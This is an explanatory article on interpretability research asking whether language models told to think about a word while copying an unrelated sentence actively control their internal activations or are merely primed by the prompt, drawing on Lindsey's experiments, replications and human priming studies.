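# Is a language model that is told to think about a concept controlling its internal state, or only primed by the prompt?

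## What happens inside a model that is told to think about one thing while writing another?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. For each prediction it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can identify some of what these numbers represent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first posted in 2025) did this with Claude, a family of models developed by Anthropic, where he works. He gave a model a sentence to copy and told it to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying. The sentence the model wrote had nothing to do with aquariums, but the activations behind it represented them, and did so more strongly than when he told the model *not* to think about them.

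Other researchers have since found the same effect in models from several other developers, so it is not unique to Claude. It is harder to tell whether the model is controlling its internal state or is only primed by the prompt. The answer depends on how a model moves information from a prompt into a reply, and on exactly what Lindsey measured.

### From prompt to next word

Claude is a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, recent Claude models split "crookedly" into "cr", "ook" and "edly". The prompt and the reply form one sequence of tokens, with the reply at the end.

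For each token, the model keeps a vector, usually thousands of numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory. At first the vector holds little more than the token's identity. Each of the model's layers, often dozens of them, then in turn reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. "The activations at layer 40" means these vectors after the fortieth layer.

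Much of a layer's work concerns one token at a time, but attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query, a vector that is a little like a search term. The head compares the query with a key at every earlier token, never a later one, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to how well their keys match the query. So if a prompt contains the word "aquariums", every token of the reply can pick up information about aquariums from it, and most of the argument over Lindsey's test concerns this effect.

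After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the latest token by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Only the final layer's output directly affects that choice, so earlier layers can hold information that never appears in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five while its middle layers carried the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

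### A direction for "aquariums"

To find out whether a vector of several thousand numbers has anything to do with aquariums, one first needs to know what aquariums look like in that space. Lindsey's recipe is short. He gives the model the request "Tell me about aquariums." and records the residual stream at the last token before the reply begins. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer it. He does the same for 100 baseline words, a mixed bag that runs from desks and gondolas to poverty and vinegar ("butterflies" is on the list twice), and subtracts their average:

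v(X) = a(X) − (1/100) × (a(b₁) + a(b₂) + … + a(b₁₀₀))

Here a(X) is the activation for the request about X, and b₁ to b₁₀₀ are the baseline words. The subtraction removes what all such requests share, such as the fact that someone wants information and expects a reply. The remainder, v(X), is the concept vector for X. If X is aquariums, v(X) represents what sets aquariums apart. Each layer has its own concept vector.

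A vector obtained this way might represent something other than the intended concept, which Lindsey lists as a limitation of his work. One check is to add the vector to a running model's activations, and this changes what the model writes roughly as expected. For example, adding the "vegetables" vector strongly produced the reply "fruits and vegetables are good for me". However, the "aquariums" vector is recorded when the model is about to talk about aquariums, so it may capture that preparation as well as the concept itself. This matters when asking whether the model is only preparing to speak.

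The next step is to compare the concept vector with the activations on the copied sentence. Lindsey uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up), and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Representation strength at a given layer is the average over the T tokens of the copied sentence:

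S(X) = (1/T) × (cos(h₁, v) + cos(h₂, v) + … + cos(h_T, v))

And the think/don't-think gap is the difference between two such averages:

gap(X) = S(X) under "think about X" − S(X) under "don't think about X"

In an invented example with three numbers per token, the activation for "Tell me about aquariums" is (2, 5, 4) and the average over the baseline words is (2, 2, 0). Subtracting the average from the activation gives the concept vector (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. The copied sentence has three tokens, each with a vector of length 13.

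| Token | Vector under "think" | Cosine | Vector under "don't think" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 3, 4) | 25/65 = 0.38 | (12, 5, 0) | 15/65 = 0.23 |
| 2 | (12, 5, 0) | 15/65 = 0.23 | (12, −4, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (12, −4, 3) | 0 | (12, 4, −3) | 0 |
| Average | | 0.21 | | 0.08 |

The gap is 0.13. The first entry, 12, represents everything the model needs for the copying. It has nothing to do with aquariums, but it is so large that the cosine is only 0.38 even at token 1, where the rest of the vector lines up perfectly with "aquariums". A small cosine in a real model therefore doesn't prove that the representation is weak. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to perpendicular, so their cosine is near 0 and a modest value can still stand out.

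The same arithmetic can make comparisons between models misleading. If another model had a 24 where this one has a 12, its token 1 would score 0.20, even though its aquarium component would be the same. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the raw projection (h · v)/|v|, which is 5 in both cases. The drawback is that the projection also grows when the whole vector is scaled up.

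### The copying test

The "think" prompt, filled in with one of Lindsey's sentences and one of his words, reads: 'Write "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else.' The "don't think" prompt is the same except that the middle instruction begins "Don't think about aquariums".

The model writes the same sentence about the clock in both conditions, and Lindsey measures the activations on that sentence's tokens. Because the text is identical, any difference in the activations has to come from the prompts, which differ only in that one instruction.

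His 50 concept words include plain objects (trumpets, bags, milk), weather and landscape (lightning, deserts, volcanoes) and some abstractions (secrecy, peace, sadness). The 50 sentences are all everyday ones. He pairs words and sentences at random, so nearly all pairs are unrelated, but a few possible pairs are not. For example, "bread" could be paired with "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", and there is also a sentence related to "lightning". Such a pair would raise the score under both instructions, so it could make the "don't think" score look a little high but should have little effect on the difference between the two scores.

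For comparison, Lindsey also computes the cosine similarity on the same tokens with the concept vectors of 100 words unrelated to the task, such as islands, observatories and periscopes. If aquariums scores no higher than these words, the instruction has had no effect. This is close to, but not the same as, a no-mention baseline, which is the strength of a concept when the prompt never contains its word. A true no-mention baseline would still measure "aquariums" but with the word removed from the prompt, in case its vector is closer to ordinary prose than most.

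Lindsey tested nine Claude models from several generations, with a wide range of ability: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, the newer Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

### What the activations showed

The aquariums example comes from Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey had settled on that layer in earlier experiments, so he didn't choose it to make this result look stronger. The activations aligned strongly with the concept vector on certain tokens of the copied sentence when the model was told to think about aquariums. The alignment was weaker, but still slightly above zero, when it was told not to.

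One example proves little, and the result varies a good deal with the choice of word and sentence. But averaged over random pairs, all nine models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and represented it less when told not to.

Two later projects ran the test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *internal state control is a general property of llms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reused Lindsey's words and sentences on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. All 14 represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Kowalski and colleagues used a slightly different prompt and their own sentences to test 25 models from seven families, and all 25 could strengthen their representation of a concept when instructed to.

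The LessWrong replication used prefill, meaning that the researchers placed the sentence in the model's reply themselves, so the model processed it without having generated it. Kowalski and colleagues let the models write the sentence and kept only the trials with a near-correct copy. The effect appears in both projects, so it does not depend on whether the model produced the words.

I would put more weight on this basic result than on anything else in the experiment.

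 The finer findings need more care.

Some models seem to keep a small trace of a concept when the prompt tells them not to think about it. In most of the Claude models, the word's score stayed above baseline under this instruction. Several researchers call this the "white bear effect", because people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The size of the effect depends on the baseline. The post *internal state control is a general property of llms* drew its baseline from the spread of scores for unrelated concepts, and its "don't think" scores were near that baseline, often slightly above it. It adds that Lindsey's layer-by-layer plots seem to use zero as the baseline, which is easier to exceed. Kowalski and colleagues compared "don't think" with a prompt that gave no instruction and never named the concept, and in most of their models the scores fell to that prompt's level.

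Lindsey also noticed that the signal jumps on some tokens of the copied sentence and nearly vanishes on others, but he saw no obvious pattern. Kowalski and colleagues have since found one. When they sorted tokens by part of speech and averaged over 20 models, the effect of "think about" was strongest on punctuation marks and determiners (words like "the" and "a"), and so was the white-bear residue. The effect also reached other kinds of token in most models, but more weakly. The researchers make a sensible guess at why: to copy a comma, a model has to keep much less specific information at that position than it does to copy a word like "crowded", which leaves more capacity for other content.

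The gap typically opens in the latter half of the layers and narrows towards the end. The open-weight models show the same late start, though the depth varies by family. This is consistent with how transformers generally work, since the earliest layers hold little beyond the identity of the current token. In the more recent Claude models, unlike in the Claude 3 models, the concept falls fully back to baseline by the final layer. This difference is relevant to whether the model is preparing to say the word.

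The last cross-model finding is that older and less capable Claude models tend to show a *larger* gap, the reverse of what one might expect if the gap measured a skill. It seems unwise to conclude much from this difference, because cosine similarities from different models are not on a common scale, as the example with 12 and 24 shows, and Lindsey warns that his nine models differ in many ways at once. The LessWrong replication tried to make models comparable by taking each word's gap at the layer where it peaks and dividing it by how much that gap varies across the 50 sentences. On this measure, neither the Qwen3 nor the Gemma 3 family shows a clear trend with size, although each family has too few models to rule one out.

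Lindsey got very similar results when he promised the model a reward for thinking about the word instead of telling it to. When the word only appeared in a positive or negative remark, such as "I often think about aquariums", the gap shrank or disappeared.

### Images, and later Claude models

An instruction to think about something acts on the concept it names. A general rise in the scores of all concept vectors could also produce a gap for aquariums, but *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found no consistent effect on an unrelated concept in a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model wrote the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a Y" while the prompt told it either to imagine an unrelated thing X or not to think about X. At layers 37 to 61, the activations aligned better with X under "imagine" than under the other instruction for 95 to 99 per cent of concepts.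 For a third concept Z, which the instruction did not mention, the figure was between 35 and 59 per cent, with no consistent advantage for either instruction.

Anthropic does not appear to have published Lindsey's exact measurement for any Claude model after Opus 4.1. The closest work is by Gurnee and colleagues, including Lindsey, on Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They used the same copying task but measured activations with their Jacobian lens. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They estimate these directions from a thousand ordinary passages of text. Applied to an activation, the lens returns a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce.

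In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes ranked near it. Other layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", which describe the side task. In the final layers, these words were replaced by "edly", the token the model had to write next.

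Over many trials, the target almost never reached the top of the list when the prompt gave no instruction. It did so on a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and that share tended to rise with model size. When the model was told to ignore it, the share was much lower but not zero. This matches Lindsey's pattern, in newer models and with a different readout, but it is not a repeat of his test. Gurnee and colleagues count a trial as a hit if the target tops the list at any one layer and token, while Lindsey averages over the whole sentence. Their "ignore" prompts call the concept irrelevant, while his forbid the thought. When they used a flat prohibition, suppression was much weaker. The rise in their hit rate under "think" instructions does not contradict Lindsey's shrinking gap, which is a difference between two cosines.

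### What Lindsey claims, and what remains open

Most of Lindsey's paper is about introspection, the ability of a model to report on its own internal states. Under his strict conditions, the report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also internally represent the state *as* a state, beyond having an impulse to say the word. The copying test involves no report, so these conditions don't apply to it. Lindsey writes that the mechanisms behind it are probably very different from those in his other experiments and that the ability may not require introspective awareness. He also sets aside the trivial sense of "control" in which a model controls its activations simply because its own parameters determine them. He means something closer to the way a person can decide to keep something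 in mind.

He is also not surprised that the word shows up on the copied sentence. He suggests that some attention heads probably attend to the earlier text fairly indiscriminately and would carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later token. He is more puzzled by why "think" carries over more of that trace than "don't think" does.

The model may be exercising deliberate control, strengthening or weakening its representation of aquariums to follow the instruction. Or it may be showing the effect of prompt priming, in which case the representation is there because the word appears in the prompt and attention carries it forward, regardless of the instruction.

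## What would count as deliberate control, and what would count as priming?

The think/don't-think gap rules out prompt priming as the whole explanation. If attention carried "aquariums" forward regardless of the instruction, both instructions would leave equally strong traces on the copied sentence, and they don't. But the gap doesn't establish deliberate control, because an instruction can change what a model retrieves from its prompt without the model regulating anything. There are at least two other explanations between priming and deliberate control.

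### Four explanations

Prompt priming is the explanation that assumes the least ability in the model. Attention carries a trace of "aquariums" forward simply because the word is in the prompt. If priming were the full explanation, a shopping list that included aquariums would leave as strong a trace as an instruction to think about them.

A slightly more complex explanation is instructed retrieval. The model still gets the word from the prompt through attention, but the surrounding words change how strongly the word is carried forward. Lindsey suggests that "think about" may lead the model to mark some of the text as worth attending to. Something similar must happen whenever a model is given two addresses and asked for the second.

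If the effect is output preparation, the model has at least the beginnings of a plan. It represents aquariums strongly as part of getting ready to write about them, but never does so because the prompt allows only the sentence about the clock. Lindsey suspects that the effect uses machinery that developed for requests to *talk* about a topic, which would make the strong representation a by-product.

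Finally, the model may regulate its own state with the goal of representing the concept strongly. It could do this with or without monitoring the result, just as a cook can set the gas to medium and leave the kitchen, or watch the pan and adjust the flame. To test for monitoring, a researcher could subtract part of the "aquariums" vector from the activations halfway through the sentence. A model that monitored its state should retrieve more than usual on the next few tokens to make up the loss. A return to the usual level would not show monitoring, since attention can fetch the word again at every token.

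More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Attention may leave a faint trace of the concept under every prompt, and the instruction may add to it. Instructed retrieval could also be how a model regulates its state, and this overlap causes most of the disagreement.

### Which of them is control?

All four count as control in the trivial sense that Lindsey sets aside, because the model's parameters always determine its activations. In any more interesting sense, nobody would call prompt priming control, but both sides should accept that regulation towards a goal is control, even without monitoring.

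A model that prepares its output is controlling its text rather than its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point about a different test, in which Ji-An and colleagues asked models to shift a measured quantity in their own activations. The paper calls the results "equally consistent with being able to control generation", an ability that nobody disputes.

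Whether instructed retrieval counts as control is contested. It is roughly Lindsey's own guess at the mechanism, yet he classifies the experiment as "intentional control of internal states" because the representation responds to instructions and promised outcomes, not only to the presence of a word. A sceptic can answer that *every* instruction changes what a model retrieves. When a prompt asks for the second of two addresses, the model presumably represents the second one more strongly while it replies, and nobody takes this as a sign of self-regulation. "Think about aquariums" may do the same thing with a word that the reply doesn't need.

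Deliberate control means that the model strengthens a representation because doing so serves an instruction or goal. Under instructed retrieval, the instruction certainly causes the strengthening, but it is less clear that the strengthening happens because it serves the instruction. Training may have tied the phrase "think about X" to stronger retrieval of X, in which case the phrase would have that effect even where it defeats the purpose of the prompt. One could check with a prompt such as "You will fail this task if you do what most people do here and think hard about aquariums", which includes the usual phrase but makes success depend on not following it. "Don't think about aquariums" creates a milder version of the same conflict, though an easy one, since "don't" is such a familiar cue.

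### Automatic and controlled processing in people

Psychologists have faced this problem since at least 1975, when Michael Posner and Charles Snyder asked people to judge whether two letters were the same. Just before each pair, participants saw a prime, which was either a plus sign or a letter. The letter could match the pair (H, then H H) or mislead (D, then F F). When 80 per cent of the primes matched, people answered faster after a matching prime and slower after a misleading one. When 80 per cent misled, a matching prime still helped a little, but a misleading one barely slowed people down. Posner and Snyder concluded that repetition speeds up processing automatically, and that a misleading prime slows people down only when they commit attention to it. Their design resembles Lindsey's in that the prime stays the same and only its value to the participant changes.

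Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider developed the distinction between automatic and controlled processes in 1977. In their theory, automatic processes are rigid habits that people build through long practice. Controlled processes are flexible, and people need them when no habit fits the task or when they have to override one. By this standard, following a one-off instruction about aquariums looks controlled, because nobody has practised it. But the standard transfers badly to language models. They are trained on enormous numbers of instructions, so an instruction with new details can still trigger a thoroughly practised response.

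Even in people, voluntary and involuntary processes are harder to separate than this. Anderson (2017), in *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof*, objects that psychologists assume a process is voluntary if it helps with the task, and call it involuntary only if they can show that it happens even when it is useless or harmful. His best evidence against this practice is that automatic processes can depend on goals. When people search for something red, irrelevant red objects capture their attention against their will, while equally conspicuous objects of other colours may not. The more an object resembles the target, the more strongly it attracts attention. In some experiments this effect persists even when the target colour changes unpredictably from trial to trial, though this finding is disputed. Similarly, objects that once signalled a reward can keep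 attracting attention after the rewards stop, even when they are irrelevant to the current task.

So a process can be graded, quick to adapt and sensitive to reward, and still be automatic. No single one of these properties would therefore prove that a model exerts control. Anderson also distinguishes preparing for a task from carrying it out. A person may choose to look for red, after which red objects attract attention without any further choice. Instructed retrieval could work the same way, with the model processing the instruction once and each token of the copied sentence then triggering retrieval automatically. Whether this counts as control depends on whether the term refers to processing the instruction or to the retrieval that follows.

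Priming in people can also depend on attention, which makes it harder to separate from control. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) studied masked priming, in which the prime appears so briefly that people don't consciously see it. They found that the priming vanished when participants focused their attention on a different moment, although many psychologists had regarded masked priming as the clearest case of automatic processing. "Prompt priming", which by definition does not depend on what the prompt asks for, is narrower than priming in the psychologists' sense, so evidence against prompt priming is not evidence against the broader kind.

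### The same distinction in language models

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) applied the distinction to 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other eight were instruct models, which, like Claude, had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations.

In the main experiment the models classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer and how much this changed with repetition:

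margin = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

priming = margin at a later appearance − margin at the first

A positive value means that repetition helped. By the fourth appearance, the base models had gained between 5.04 and 6.89. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, this multiplies the odds of the right answer by roughly 150 to 1,000. The number of words between appearances made no difference. The instruct models mostly gained less, and two of them did worse on repeated words. In five of the eight, the benefit reliably shrank as the distance between appearances grew.

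In a second experiment, models completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where many words would fit, after the target word had appeared in other sentences. Base models again gained more (2.11 to 4.12, against 0.61 to 1.85 for instruct models), and again only the instruct models were sensitive to distance.

People fell in between. In the living/nonliving task, the average response time of 40 volunteers dropped from 648 to 539 milliseconds over four appearances. In the sentence task, another 38 volunteers produced the target word 11.2 per cent of the time with no earlier exposure, 28.4 per cent after one and 41.7 per cent after three. The benefit faded with distance, as in the instruct models, but earlier exposure never made performance worse.

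Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and instruct models process them in a controlled way. Their most persuasive evidence comes from disabling the ten attention heads whose attention to a word's earlier appearances best predicted priming. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced priming from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruct version, priming barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. Most instruct models still attended to the earlier appearances, but how strongly they did so hardly correlated with how much they gained from the repetition.

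The labels "automatic" and "controlled" are harder to accept. When Ren and Wang replaced the model's earlier answers with dots, leaving only the repeated words, base models kept about 15 per cent of the benefit. Most of what looks like automatic reactivation of a word therefore depends on having an earlier answer to copy. (Instruct models mostly did worse than at the first appearance.) Fading with distance is also weak evidence of control, because human memory fades in much the same way without any effort to remember. Ren and Wang leave open what holds the effect back in instruct models. It may be a way of resolving conflicts, or a general avoidance of repetition acquired in training, which would itself be automatic.

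The study never told a model to attend to a word or to ignore it, and it measured answers rather than activations, so it can't settle what happens in the copying test. It does make simple carry-over a less obvious default for Claude than for a base model, because in an instruct model, attention to an earlier word doesn't determine the word's later effect.

### Control without introspection

A model may seem to need introspection to control its internal state. For introspection in a strong sense, Singh and colleagues require both privileged access, meaning information that the input alone doesn't provide, and second-order computation, meaning that the model has representations *about* its own representations. For example, a representation of aquariums is first-order, but one with the content "I am representing aquariums strongly" is second-order.

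Introspection requires more than using an internal state. A model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. The researchers compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses values in memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. A correct report isn't enough either. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew unusually long could be right nearly every time without representing the activations as activations.

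Instructed retrieval, output preparation and regulation without monitoring require only a goal and a means of reaching it. They don't require a model to represent its own states as states, and even monitoring might not. An old thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature because its metal strip bends with the heat and switches the boiler on and off, but nothing in it represents its own states in that way. A layer that strengthened its representation of "aquariums" whenever it was too weak would be a similarly simple feedback loop. Lindsey agrees that the copying test may not involve introspective awareness as he defines it, so showing that models lack introspection would not show that they lack control.

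Evidence of monitored control would count in favour of introspection, and this inference is a little stronger than the one from introspection to control. Singh and colleagues list some findings that would strengthen the case for introspection, though none would be conclusive. One is that the model uses the supposed second-order representation as information about its own processing, for example to control it. They would also want the representation to respond to the state itself and not to a cue that usually accompanies it, such as the length of a vector.

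### Does "deliberate" add anything?

If researchers traced the whole path by which "think about" leads certain attention heads to copy more of "aquariums" into the reply, they could predict the gap from that path. Adding that the model did this deliberately would seem to predict nothing further. A program can likewise compute a value and never print it, and no programmer would say the program is deliberately keeping that value in mind.

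The usual reply is that human control has mechanisms too, so finding a mechanism in a model doesn't by itself rule out control. Posner and Petersen (1990) proposed to explain how people exert voluntary control over more automatic brain systems by studying attention both as a set of cognitive operations and as the activity of neurons. Nobody thinks a successful explanation would show that people never controlled their attention.

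This reply correctly shows that a process can have a mechanism and still be deliberate. It doesn't show that what the model does is deliberate, because the knee-jerk reflex also has a mechanism and isn't deliberate.

A good reason to call the control "deliberate" would be that doing so lets us predict something that a description of one circuit does not. If the model is pursuing a goal, then a command, a promised reward, a number on a scale and a riddle whose answer is "aquariums" should all lead to the same internal state, even in unfamiliar wording. A circuit tied to the phrase "think about" would work only for familiar wording. Models may well fall between these cases, as people do, who control some of their thoughts and not others.

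### What each explanation predicts

Some of these predictions can't be tested with the gap alone, because it doesn't show whether "think" strengthens a representation, "don't think" weakens it, or both. Kowalski and colleagues therefore compare each instruction separately with the no-mention baseline. They express the difference as d′ (d-prime), the distance between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the average strength were 5 without an instruction and 11 with one, and scores typically varied by 3, d′ would be 2.

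For a graded instruction, the researchers ask the model to think about the concept "at intensity 1 out of 4", then 2, 3 and 4, and compute the rank correlation between the requested intensity and the concept's measured strength. The correlation is 1 if the strength rises with each level and about 0 if the number has no effect. For a timed instruction, they ask the model to think about the concept only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, and compare the concept's strength inside and outside that part.

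The last three columns of the table describe what each explanation adds to the faint trace that attention may leave anyway. The predictions of instructed retrieval are the least definite, because they depend on which phrases training has tied to stronger retrieval. Anderson's examples suggest that a good result with rewards or graded instructions could fit instructed retrieval as well as regulation. Using a target that the prompt never names distinguishes these two explanations more clearly. The final layer is more useful for detecting output preparation.

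| Test | Prompt priming | Instructed retrieval | Output preparation | Regulation towards a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mention ("I often think about aquariums") | As strong as under "think" | Weaker than under "think" | Little, unless the remark invites a reply about aquariums | Nothing, since the prompt sets no goal |
| Negated instruction ("don't think about") | As strong as under "think" | Weaker than under "think", perhaps still above the no-mention baseline | Weak, since the model has no reason to write about the word | At the no-mention baseline, or as near as the model can get |
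| Incentive (reward or punishment for thinking about the word) | No difference between reward and punishment | A difference if the wording resembles a familiar instruction | A difference if the reward makes writing about the word likelier | A difference that follows the value of the outcome, whatever the wording |
| Final layer | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Still above baseline, unless the next word of the copy drowns it out | Can return to baseline, since the goal concerns the internal state and not the text |
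| Graded instruction ("intensity 3 out of 4") | All levels equal | In order only if training has tied such wording to stronger retrieval | In order only if a higher level makes writing about the word likelier | In order, including on unfamiliar scales |
| Unnamed target | No strengthening | None, unless the model has already worked out the target while reading the prompt | Strengthening if the model is getting ready to write about the target | Strengthening, if the model can work out the target |

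## Does the effect go beyond the word being in the prompt?

Prompt priming can't explain the gap between "think" and "don't think", but it could still produce most of what Lindsey measured. Suppose any prompt containing "aquariums" raises the concept's score a lot, and "think about" raises it a little more. There would still be a gap, but most of the score under "think" would come from the word's presence. Measuring what the instruction adds requires a comparison with prompts that mention aquariums without asking the model to think about them.

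### Lindsey's statement controls

Lindsey tried three such prompts on Opus 4.1. Each asks for the usual copying and replaces the instruction with a remark, which has an affirmative and a negative version:

- "There is [no] such thing as aquariums", placed before the sentence to copy
- "I [don't] often think about aquariums", also placed before it
- "For what it's worth, I [don't] often think about aquariums", placed after it

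These controls test whether the gap comes from negation. A model may represent any negated word more weakly, since a text that begins "There is no milk" seldom goes on to describe the milk. If that explained the gap, "There is no such thing as aquariums" should lower the concept about as much as "Don't think about aquariums" does. But for all three remarks, the gap between the affirmative and negative versions was clearly smaller than for the instructions, or there was none.

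The second and third remarks are the most informative, because they contain the very words "think about aquariums". Those words evidently don't produce the gap wherever they occur. In these remarks it is the user who does the thinking, and the model has nothing to do except copy the sentence. (Lindsey also tried promising a reward if the *user* thinks about aquariums, with a similarly weak result.)

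### A small gap can hide a strong mention effect

Lindsey's conclusion is about the difference between two versions of each remark. That difference could be zero because neither version raises the concept, or because both raise it equally. In the invented numbers below, two models show the same differences between versions but respond differently to a mention of the concept.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
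|---|---|---|
| No mention of aquariums | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "I often think about aquariums" | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| "I don't often think about aquariums" | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| "Don't think about aquariums" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "Think about aquariums" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Both models have a think/don't-think gap of 0.13 and no gap between the remarks. To separate them, one can split the total rise under "think" into two parts:

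S(think) − S(no mention) = (S(mention) − S(no mention)) + (S(think) − S(mention))

The effect of mentioning the concept and the additional effect of the instruction to think about it total 0.19 in both models. In model A, the mention contributes 0.06 and the instruction 0.13. In model B, the mention contributes 0.16 and the instruction only 0.03, so priming accounts for most of the representation. Model B does respond to instructions, but mainly by weakening the concept's representation when the prompt forbids thinking about it.

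The split requires a no-mention baseline, and Lindsey's comparison with unrelated words such as periscopes doesn't provide one.

### Bare mentions in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on neutral mentions in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that told the model to concentrate on a target, prompts that told it to ignore the target, and prompts that named the target with no instruction attached. They used five to eight wordings for each kind. As before, they counted a trial as a hit if the target ranked first in their Jacobian lens at any layer and token.

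The target almost never reached the top when the prompt didn't mention it. A bare mention put it there on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. This held both when the model had to keep a category such as citrus fruits in mind and when it had to work out a sum. A third task, counting the characters in a line, gave a different pattern. The researchers suspect that this task is harder to perform and to specify, and Opus 4.5's precision ranged from 14 to 56 per cent depending on how they worded the request.

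On this evidence, Claude looks a good deal like model B: most of the effect of "concentrate on" is already there after a mention. However, the scoring may exaggerate the similarity between the two prompts. A target that surfaces once counts as much as one that stays at the top throughout the sentence. Suppose that a trial offers 20 independent chances for a hit, and that the target comes top with probability 0.1 each time after a mention and 0.3 after an instruction. The share of trials with at least one hit is then

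1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88 after a mention

1 − 0.7²⁰ > 0.99 after an instruction

So a threefold difference in how often the target appears would shrink to about 12 percentage points. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones are not independent, but any count of this type shrinks differences near the top of its range. An average over all layers and tokens would better show how much the instruction adds.

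The same experiment provides strong evidence that Claude doesn't simply carry the word forward. In every model tested, prompts such as "X is irrelevant to this task" brought the target well below the rate for a bare mention. Both prompts contain the word, so its presence can't account for the difference. The irrelevance prompt is also a statement rather than a command, so Lindsey's remarks can't have failed to move the representation just because they were statements. A better explanation is that they gave no indication of what to do with the word.

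Telling the model "Whatever you do, do not think about X" had much less effect. The target's rate was roughly the same as when the prompt only mentioned X. Gurnee and colleagues call this a white-bear effect, in which trying to suppress a thought brings it back, but naming the concept is enough to explain the result.

### The statement controls in 14 open-weight models

The replication on the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families tested whether Lindsey's controls give the same result outside Claude. Its 19 prompts covered Lindsey's instructions, incentives and remarks, plus three prompts adapted from Gurnee and colleagues: "Concentrate on X while you write", "X is irrelevant to this task" and the emphatic ban.

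Like Lindsey, they averaged the cosine over the sentence. They used prefill, so they had no miscopied sentences to discard. Their baseline was the range covering 95 per cent of the scores for unrelated concepts, such as umbrellas and kaleidoscopes.

In the Gemma models, a few dimensions of the residual stream hold values so large that they dominate the cosine. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the activations from 50 prompts that asked only for copying and subtracted this average from every activation they measured. None of these prompts contained a concept word, so a corrected score of zero in Gemma corresponds roughly to a no-mention baseline. The other two families did not need the correction, so a score of zero for them means only that the activation is at right angles to the concept vector.

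The remarks produced a much smaller gap than "think" and "don't think" did, but incentives produced one that was only somewhat smaller. Negation is therefore a poor explanation of the gap in these models too.

The instructions "Concentrate on X" and "X is irrelevant to this task" gave no more control than Lindsey's original pair. This is surprising because, in the Claude results, calling the target irrelevant worked much better than forbidding it. The models may respond differently, but the experiments also used different measures. An average cosine reflects small changes across the whole sentence, while the Jacobian lens count reflects only whether the concept ranks above every other word at some point, so an instruction could affect one much more than the other.

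These results concern the gap between two prompts that both contain the word, so they can't distinguish model A from model B.

### Gemma 3 27B with the word left out

Another replication of Lindsey's test, on Gemma 3 27B, included the no-mention baseline. The researcher ran every combination of Lindsey's 50 words and 50 sentences, once under "think" and once under "don't think", and used a third prompt that only requested the sentence. Because this prompt contained no concept word, one reply per sentence could serve as the baseline for all 50 words. The three conditions produced 5,050 replies in total.

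The researcher measured the concept in three ways. The first was the cosine with a concept vector. On Gemma, vectors made by Lindsey's recipe did not reliably distinguish a passage about a concept from an unrelated passage when neither used the concept word, so the researcher made a second set from activations on the word's own tokens in four short sentences, one of them about someone writing an essay on the topic. The effects went in the same direction with both sets and were generally larger with the second.

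Even so, the cosines varied so much between concepts that the effect of the instruction was hard to see. The researcher dealt with this by comparing each word and sentence only with itself:

Δ = S(instruction) − S(no mention)

Likewise, weighing the same people before and after a diet can reveal a loss that the differences between people would hide. Under the "think" instruction, Δ began to rise at about layer 30 of the model's 62 and levelled off above layer 40. Under "don't think", Δ was positive but at most a tenth as large.

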